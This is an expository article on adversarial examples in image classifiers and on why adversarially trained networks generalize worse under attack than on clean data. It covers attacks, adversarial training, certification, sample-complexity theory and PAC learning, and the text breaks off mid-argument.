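# Why robust generalization is harder than standard generalization in deep networks

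## Adversarial examples, robust error and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. A deep neural network turns the brightness values of a picture's pixels into a label, such as "cat" or "truck", through a long chain of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers used in those calculations, called weights, on labelled examples. The trained network may label nearly every new picture correctly and yet mislabel nearly every one after a change too faint for a person to notice. Training on altered pictures makes a network more resistant to such changes, but the improvement is much larger on the training pictures than on new ones. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for that difference.

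### Discovery

Security researchers had long studied messages and programs crafted to evade spam filters and malware detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that crafted inputs can also fool deep image classifiers. Given a picture $x$ and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give $x+r$ that label. One of their networks was AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet, the benchmark of millions of photographs in hundreds of object categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). For every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see and that fooled the network. In one illustration, AlexNet labels a whole set of almost invisibly altered photographs as ostriches.

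Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Surprisingly, adversarial examples can also transfer, meaning that an example made for one model causes errors in another. When Szegedy and colleagues fed the altered digits from each of six small models to the other five, error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Some examples were even misclassified by networks whose training sets had no pictures in common with the original model's, which made it hard to dismiss the effect as an accident of one training run.

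### Standard error and robust error

Write $f$ for the classifier, and suppose that pictures $x$ with their correct labels $y$ come from some distribution. Standard error is the chance of a mistake on a new, unaltered picture:

$$\text{standard error} = \Pr\big(f(x) \neq y\big).$$

Standard accuracy is the rest. For the robust counterpart we need a perturbation set $B(x)$, which contains every version of $x$ that an attacker may produce. Robust error is the chance that at least one of them fools the classifier:

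$$\text{robust error} = \Pr\big(\text{there is some } x' \in B(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\big).$$

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since $x$ belongs to $B(x)$, robust error is never lower than standard error. An example counts as a robust error if the model misclassifies any point in $B(x)$, no matter how many.

Two perturbation sets are most common in the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") limit caps the change to each number in the input separately, so that $\lvert x'_i - x_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon$. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The customary values of $\varepsilon$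 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these values for its public leaderboard of robust models.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every number by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ attacker is limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5 but can change a single number by that much, which is half its range. Neither attacker's set of allowed changes therefore contains the other's.

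Researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout $B(x)$. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers are not bound by this limit. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker. They also assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights, which is the usual assumption below.

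### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the effect needs nothing as complicated as a deep network. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and chooses one class if the total (the score) is above some threshold and the other class if it is below. An attacker who adds $\delta_i$ to each input changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. With every $\delta_i$ limited to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, the best move is to push each input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its weight's sign dictates. Each term then contributes $\varepsilon \lvert w_i \rvert$, the most it can, and the score shifts by

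$$\varepsilon \sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert .$$

Suppose the input has 3,072 numbers, every weight has size 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255. Changing a single input moves the score by at most about 0.0003, but the attacker's changes together move it by about 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, which is why random noise has so little effect. The ratio between the two combined shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 55, so it grows with the size of the image.

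Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a change that leaves the digits legible to people, the error rate rose to 99%. The same method is only approximate for a deep network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability) with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It requires only one gradient, and it raised a convolutional network's error rate on CIFAR-10 to 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The researchers took its success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near their inputs, which they attributed partly to designers choosing components that are easy to train.

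### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \Big( \max_{x' \in B(x)} \text{loss}(\theta, x', y) \Big).$$

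The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so the trained network's robustness depends on how good the approximation is. Goodfellow and colleagues had used their one-step method, and training with it cut one network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error above 86%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger $\varepsilon$, a network can fit the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces and still have no resistance to an attack that takes more steps.

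Their more patient attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon = 8$, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within 8 of the original picture in every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Where a value has strayed more than 8 from the original, pull it back to the limit. (This is the projection.)
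5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times in all.

The training procedure then updates the weights on the altered pictures as if they were ordinary training data, and attacks the updated network in the next round. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because deep networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

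To test whether PGD is a strong enough attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

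### What an attack can and cannot establish

An attack that succeeds on a picture proves that the network is not robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under an attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

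The bound that an attack gives on robust error can be badly loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions, so the apparent robustness was a numerical artefact.

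Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and several of the defences failed. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but its result is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

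A formal certificate is a proof that no point in $B(x)$ changes the label, so the share of pictures with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One method that takes little compute works through the network layer by layer, calculating an interval for each number that contains every value the attacker could cause. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the proof is complete. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. The resulting certificate is for an $\ell_2$ limit and has a small chance of being wrong (at most one in a thousand in the experiments).

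The gap between the two bounds is large. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within its 1,000-second limit. Networks designed for certification do better but have lower standard accuracy. The best in their comparison had 40.4% certified accuracy and only 54.8% standard accuracy. Most reported robust accuracies therefore come from attacks, and the true values may be lower.

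### The puzzle

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using PGD adversarial training. By the end, the network fitted the training set fully, even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was about 47%, roughly 50 points lower than on training images, while its standard test accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, the same procedure gave about 90% robust accuracy, with similar results on training and test images.

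The CIFAR-10 network learned to withstand PGD on its 50,000 training images, but it failed to do so on about half of new images of the same kind. The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust error on new examples and robust error on the training examples. On unaltered images, the same network's generalization gap was only a little over ten percentage points.

Training a model for robustness usually lowers its standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of about 8 points. This is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found a mean drop of 7.6 points at the 8/255 limit, although the most robust model on the leaderboard now combines 93.6% standard accuracy with 75.3% robust accuracy.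 This drop is different from the generalization gap, and a network can have a large drop and no gap. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every picture the same label, so they did as badly on the training set as on new pictures.

This gap matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker looks for it directly. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) therefore proposes measuring such systems by how often deliberate attacks succeed and how hard it is to find a new failure. Training on the failures that testers find may not be enough, because, as Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out, users may later try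 inputs the testers never considered, or search with more resources. The CIFAR-10 result is a small, measurable example of this problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve. Whether it does depends a good deal on what causes the gap.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning, and that CIFAR-10 may have too few. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks did better under attack, which suggests that ordinary networks are too small to represent the more complex decision boundaries that robustness requires. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, describe robust overfitting, in which robust error on new images starts to rise partway through training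 while robust error on the training images keeps falling. Another explanation is non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a permitted perturbation can reverse. Some theorists argue that accuracy and robustness conflict, so the best classifier for ordinary images cannot also be the best one under attack. Geometric explanations include the possibility that most points in high-dimensional space lie close to a misclassified one, and the fact that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

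## The view that robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning in an artificial distribution, then looked for the same pattern in real datasets. They used an artificial distribution because proving that CIFAR-10 has too few pictures for robust learning would require the probability distribution that photographs come from, which nobody can write down.

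### The two-Gaussian model

In the artificial problem, each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One class has its centre at a point $\mu$ and the other at the opposite point $-\mu$. An example is its class centre plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, drawn independently for each coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

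The length of $\mu$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates typically have size 1. The learner has to estimate $\mu$ from labelled examples. The attacker can change each coordinate of an input by at most $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit).

Schmidt and colleagues proved three theorems about this model, for noise of up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. First, a single labelled example is enough, with high probability, for 99% standard accuracy. Second, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, provided $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4. (If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example will do here too.) The third theorem is a lower bound. When the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$ and the number of examples is below a constant times

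$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is practically a coin toss. The lower bound holds for any type of classifier and any amount of computing power. The second and third theorems agree up to the logarithm, so the number of examples that robustness requires grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, while standard accuracy needs one example at any dimension.

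*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds the same contrast in simplified transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learn the task from examples in their input. They need only one example to get close to the best possible standard error, but on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples to get close to the best possible robust error.

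### Why noisy weights help the attacker

The simplest learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results. This gives a linear classifier with weights

$$w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g',$$

where $g'$ is again standard Gaussian noise. The weights are the true centre plus an error that shrinks as $n$ grows.

This classifier's score on a new example is counted as positive when it favours the right class. The average score is $\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, which is about $d$ because the errors in the weights have random signs and mostly cancel. The errors still make the score more variable. Its standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the length of $w$, or about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$ when $n = 1$ and $\sigma$ is large. The score is reliably positive as long as $d$ is well above $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which gives the limit on the noise that $\sigma$ be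 well below $d^{1/4}$.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the attacker can lower the score of any linear classifier by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The errors in the weights do not cancel in this sum, because the absolute value makes every term positive. When the error in each weight is much larger than 1, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack lowers the score by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. This is less than the average score $d$ only if $n$ is above roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$ of order $\sqrt d$, $n$ must therefore exceed a multiple of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, as in the theorem.

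In this example, $d = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of the class centres is $+1$ or $-1$, the noise is 5 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The noise in each coordinate is therefore five times the signal. The average score is about 10,000 in every row of this table.

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Score lost to the attack | Standard deviation of score | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
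| 1 | 4.07 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 99.996% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 9,800 | 1,220 | over 99.99% | 57% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 7,530 | 935 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| centre known exactly | 1.00 | 5,000 | 500 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With one training example, the attack lowers the score by twice its average, and the classifier gets almost every new input wrong. With ten examples, the average score after the attack is 2,470, which is 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Standard accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is already very high with one example.

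The classifier built from one example also classifies that example correctly under every permitted attack. The example's noise is part of the weights, so the example scores about 260,000, and the attack lowers that by only 20,300. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% on the training set and close to zero on new data. The CIFAR-10 network shows a less extreme form of the same pattern, which here occurs in a classifier with no hidden layers.

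### Why no other learner can do much better

These calculations concern one particular learner. The lower bound covers all of them, and its proof works by asking how much the training examples can reveal about $\mu$. Schmidt and colleagues draw $\mu$ at random, so that a learner starts with no idea where it lies. After $n$ noisy examples, the best estimate of $\mu$ is a vector $m$ whose coordinates have a typical size of

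$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}},$$

which is small when $n$ is far below $\sigma^2$. If every coordinate of $m$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from new examples of class $+1$ and add it to new examples of class $-1$. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing. The logarithm enters because even the largest of the $d$ coordinates has to stay below $\varepsilon$.

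The attacker in this proof computes one fixed change per class from the training set, without looking at the classifier. These changes reduce every classifier trained on those examples to chance accuracy. Adversarial examples therefore transfer between classifiers in this setting, because all the classifiers lack the same information.

However, the constants in the proof are weak. At $d = 10{,}000$, with the noise and $\varepsilon$ of the worked example, the lower bound does not rule out learning from even a single example. If the noise stays at half of $d^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, $d$ must reach nearly four million before the bound does. The theorem shows how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it gives no usable estimate for an image of 3,072 numbers.

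### Binary features

Adversarial training on MNIST leaves hardly any generalization gap, which seems to contradict the theory. Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a second artificial distribution. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so the model makes every coordinate $+1$ or $-1$. Each coordinate matches the class centre with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for 99% standard accuracy.

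When $\tau$ is near that minimum, linear classifiers need on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples to do clearly better than chance under attack. They cannot be very robust once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, so the relevant values of $\varepsilon$ are around $d^{-1/4}$. The requirement is therefore again about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

A small non-linear step removes the problem: the classifier first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ if it is zero or more and to $-1$ if it is negative. Any change smaller than 1 then disappears before the weights are applied, and one example is enough for 99% *robust* accuracy. No such step exists in the Gaussian model, because a coordinate can take any value and rounding would lose information. The two distributions are about equally easy for standard learning, but robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$ times more examples in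 the Gaussian model. Knowing that a dataset is easy to classify therefore doesn't help much in predicting how hard it is to classify robustly.

### Experiments with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the effect in real data by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed digits). Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and recorded the best accuracy for each subset size across the network sizes and training values of $\varepsilon$ they tried.

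On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took significantly more examples than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. SVHN was the most informative dataset because it is so large. Its standard accuracy peaked with far fewer examples than its robust accuracy did.

The researchers then tested the rounding idea on MNIST by replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters that respond only to pixels above a threshold. The modified networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Even with ordinary training, they came close to the best robust accuracy then known for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The original first layer could have learned the same filters, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why the original network was less robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference, as the theory predicts.

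The thresholding result is better evidence than the subset curves, because almost any learning curve rises with more data. The CIFAR-10 curve also stops at 50,000 images, with robust accuracy still below 50%. That is consistent with a shortage of data, but we can't tell from it how many more images would be enough.

### Unlabelled examples

If robust learning does need more examples, it matters whether those examples need labels, because unlabelled images are much easier to collect. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that labels are mostly unnecessary. Robustness requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same near each natural input, and a classifier can be trained for that without the correct label.

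Carmon and colleagues' method, robust self-training, starts by training an ordinary classifier on the labelled data. That classifier labels the unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses both sets. In the Gaussian model, the first classifier may be wrong about a third of the time. A wrongly labelled example pulls the average towards $-\mu$ instead of $\mu$, which shortens the final weight vector but barely changes its direction. Only the direction matters for a linear classifier. Carmon and colleagues proved that the labels needed for modest standard accuracy are also enough for 99.9% robust accuracy, given enough unlabelled inputs. With the constants in their proofs, robust self-training needs 72 times as many inputs as learning from fully labelled data, however large $d$ is.

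Two concurrent papers reached similar conclusions in the same model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that one labelled example can be enough when the rest are unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) finds that robust learning can then be almost as easy as standard learning.

Carmon and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They used a classifier to select pictures that resembled the ten classes, and left out any close to the test set. At the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and standard accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same pictures gave 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the additional pictures improve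 robustness only when the training procedure is designed for it.

The additional images in SVHN have labels, so the effect of adding them could be measured both with and without the labels. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, adversarial training on 73,000 images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images.

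These results support the sample-size explanation more directly than the subset experiments do, because robust accuracy keeps rising as data is added beyond the original dataset. The returns seem to diminish, since the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of the full 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues caution that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to interpret. Later work used synthetic images instead of collected ones and measured the gains at much larger scales.

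### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

A factor of $\sqrt d$ is manageable. For a CIFAR-10 image, where $d = 3072$, it is about 55. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a problem in which the number of examples has to grow exponentially with the dimension.

The first $d-1$ coordinates of an input are random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to every combination of signs. The last coordinate is that label multiplied by a tiny positive number $\delta$, so its sign matches the label. A classifier that reads this sign is trivial to learn and has 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to the nearest sign, and looks up the label under $\phi$.

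The hard part is learning $\phi$. An attacker who may change the input by $\delta$ can set the last coordinate to zero, leaving only the signs. Since $\phi$ is arbitrary, the labels of some sign combinations give no information about the others, and the learner can only guess the label of a combination missing from the training set. With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep any learner's average robust accuracy from exceeding 50.6%, because there are about 4.2 million combinations of 22 signs and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them.

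Exponentially many examples are also sufficient under fairly general conditions. If inputs lie in a bounded region and some classifier is robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes of size $\delta$, then with about $37\,(1/\delta)^d$ examples, a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example is 99% robust to changes half as large. For images, this number is too large to be practical. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 pictures effectively vary in about 28 dimensions, and that a training set would need at least $10^{31}$ pictures for a typical new picture to be within a Euclidean distance of about 1 of one of them.

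No real dataset has labels as arbitrary as $\phi$, but images might pose a milder form of the same problem. To test this, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into its principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. For robust training they used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which gives a certificate of robustness for each picture. They considered changes to a picture of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance.

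An ordinary network that saw only components 513 to 3,072, which hold 2% of the variance, still classified 85% of test pictures correctly. These components resemble the last coordinate because they predict the label well, but a small change can erase them. An ordinary network that saw only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, fit the training pictures almost perfectly but classified only 43% of test pictures correctly. These components resemble the signs, which are hard to alter and hard to learn from.

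The researchers then combined the first 16 components with the faint ones and left out those in between. Ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy on these images. Robust training reached 65% certified accuracy on the training set but only 35% on the test set. With all components present, certified test accuracy was 62%, so the components in between carry information that a robust network can learn. CIFAR-10 has the same elements as the artificial problem but is much easier.

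Prach and Lampert repeated the subset experiment with total computation held fixed, so larger training sets could not help merely by giving the network more training. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Training longer on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the gains soon levelled off.

### When more data or adversarial training hurts

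Some results appear to conflict with this view. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that, in the Gaussian model, the difference between an adversarially trained linear classifier and an ordinary one can grow as the training set grows. When $\varepsilon$ is larger than every coordinate of the class centre, the difference widens with every additional example. When $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all of them, the difference first widens and later shrinks to zero, and the widening stage can last arbitrarily long as $\varepsilon$ approaches the size of the coordinates.

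However, the difference they measured is in loss on unaltered inputs, so it concerns how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on those inputs and doesn't show what happens under attack. Their learner keeps a feature if its average strength in the training data is above $\varepsilon$ and otherwise sets its weight to zero. Suppose the true strength is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.2. With few examples, the measured strength is often above 1.2 by chance, and the learner keeps the feature, which helps on unaltered inputs. With many examples, the measured strength settles near 1 and the learner drops the feature. This makes the classifier worse on unaltered inputs but better under attack, since an attacker can more than cancel the feature.

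Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, measured how a robust classifier's loss on unaltered inputs changes with more training data. The loss falls steadily if the attacker is weak, can fall, rise and fall again if the attacker is of medium strength, and eventually rises and keeps rising if the attacker is strong. Larger datasets may therefore fail to restore lost standard accuracy, but this does not contradict the claim that robust accuracy improves with more examples.

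In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied visible attacks on the information that identifies the class, such as covering a 2 by 2 block of pixels. Adversarial training against this attack gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, but a lower one on large subsets. This fits the view that robust learning needs more examples, since adversarial training helped only when there was enough data. It also shows a practical risk of using adversarial training on a small dataset.

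### From artificial distributions to images

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They found that most of the mathematical results rely on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Such results can still refute a general claim by providing a counterexample. Before 2018, much research assumed that a training set large enough for high standard accuracy was also large enough for robustness. The Gaussian model is a simple counterexample to this assumption. It also shows that adversarial examples can occur without any fault in the network or the training algorithm.

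The models cannot establish how many images a robust classifier needs. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why their lower bound may not apply to real images. The noise in images may be much smaller, relative to the differences between classes, than the theorem assumes. The theorem also concerns learners that have to work for almost any class centre, whereas an image classifier only has to work for images. If it started with some knowledge of what objects look like, it would have less to learn from examples.

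The number of examples needed for robust learning depends on how many candidate classifiers the learner cannot rule out in advance. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that if a finite collection of classifiers contains a robust one, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the collection's size is enough to find a classifier nearly as good, given unlimited computing time. This result is consistent with both of the hard cases. If every coordinate of the Gaussian class centre is $+1$ or $-1$, there are $2^d$ possible centres, and the logarithm is of order $d$, which is larger than $\sqrt d$. In the problem of Prach and Lampert, there are $2^{2^{d-1}}$ possible rules, and the logarithm is exponential in $d$.

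*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the number of examples needed for robust learning can grow exponentially with the size of the change the attacker may make, even for simple classes of classifier and natural distributions. However, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness multiplies the number needed by at most a constant when the comparison is between worst cases over all distributions.

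For images, one source of prior knowledge is the design of the network. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. This helps a great deal in ordinary classification. But when Prach and Lampert trained their certified networks for long enough, the convolutional ones were hardly more robust than those without convolution. Convolution therefore does not seem to supply much of the prior knowledge that would reduce the amount of data that robust training needs.

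## Whether robustness costs extra examples in the worst case

In the Gaussian model, where the data come from one particular distribution, robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning. Learning theorists usually ask how many examples a learner needs when the distribution could be anything. Two papers from 2026 proved that in this worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning. Their learners take a vote among many robustly trained classifiers. The vote matters because, for some problems, a single classifier with no robust errors on the training set can still do badly on new data, however large the training set is.

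### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The usual framework for such questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner has a class of candidate classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given design. It receives $n$ labelled examples and must output a classifier whose error is at most $\eta$ above that of the best one in the class. It may fail with some small probability $\delta$, since the examples may be unrepresentative. The same $n$ has to work for every distribution of examples. In the "realizable" case, some classifier in the class makes no errors, while the "agnostic" case drops that assumption.

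The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers on a line that label everything above some cut-off $+1$ and everything below it $-1$ have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points $+1$ and the upper one $-1$. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$. When a class can label a set of points in every possible way, knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the others, so a learner has to see most of them.

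For ordinary learning, the VC dimension $V$ determines how many examples are necessary and sufficient. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* explains, the upper and lower bounds are both linear in $V$. In the realizable case the number is of the order of

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta},$$

and in the agnostic case $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$. A very simple learner comes close to this: it picks any classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training set.

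In the robust version of the problem, the learner knows the perturbation set $B(x)$, and robust error replaces error. The corresponding simple learner is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks a classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the training set. Adversarial training approximates it in practice. Ordinary and robust empirical risk minimisation are both "proper" learners, meaning they always output a member of the class. An "improper" learner may output anything, such as a majority vote of several members. In ordinary PAC learning, proper learners are good enough.

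### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that proper learners can fail at robust learning even when the VC dimension is 1. Their example uses $3n$ inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all of these inputs $+1$, but in each of $n$ perturbation sets it labels one altered input $-1$. The class contains one classifier for every way of choosing $n$ perturbation sets out of the $3n$, and no two classifiers label the same altered input $-1$.

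The VC dimension is 1 because at most one classifier labels any given point $-1$. To label two points $a$ and $b$ in every possible way, the class would need two classifiers that label $a$ as $-1$, one for each label of $b$.

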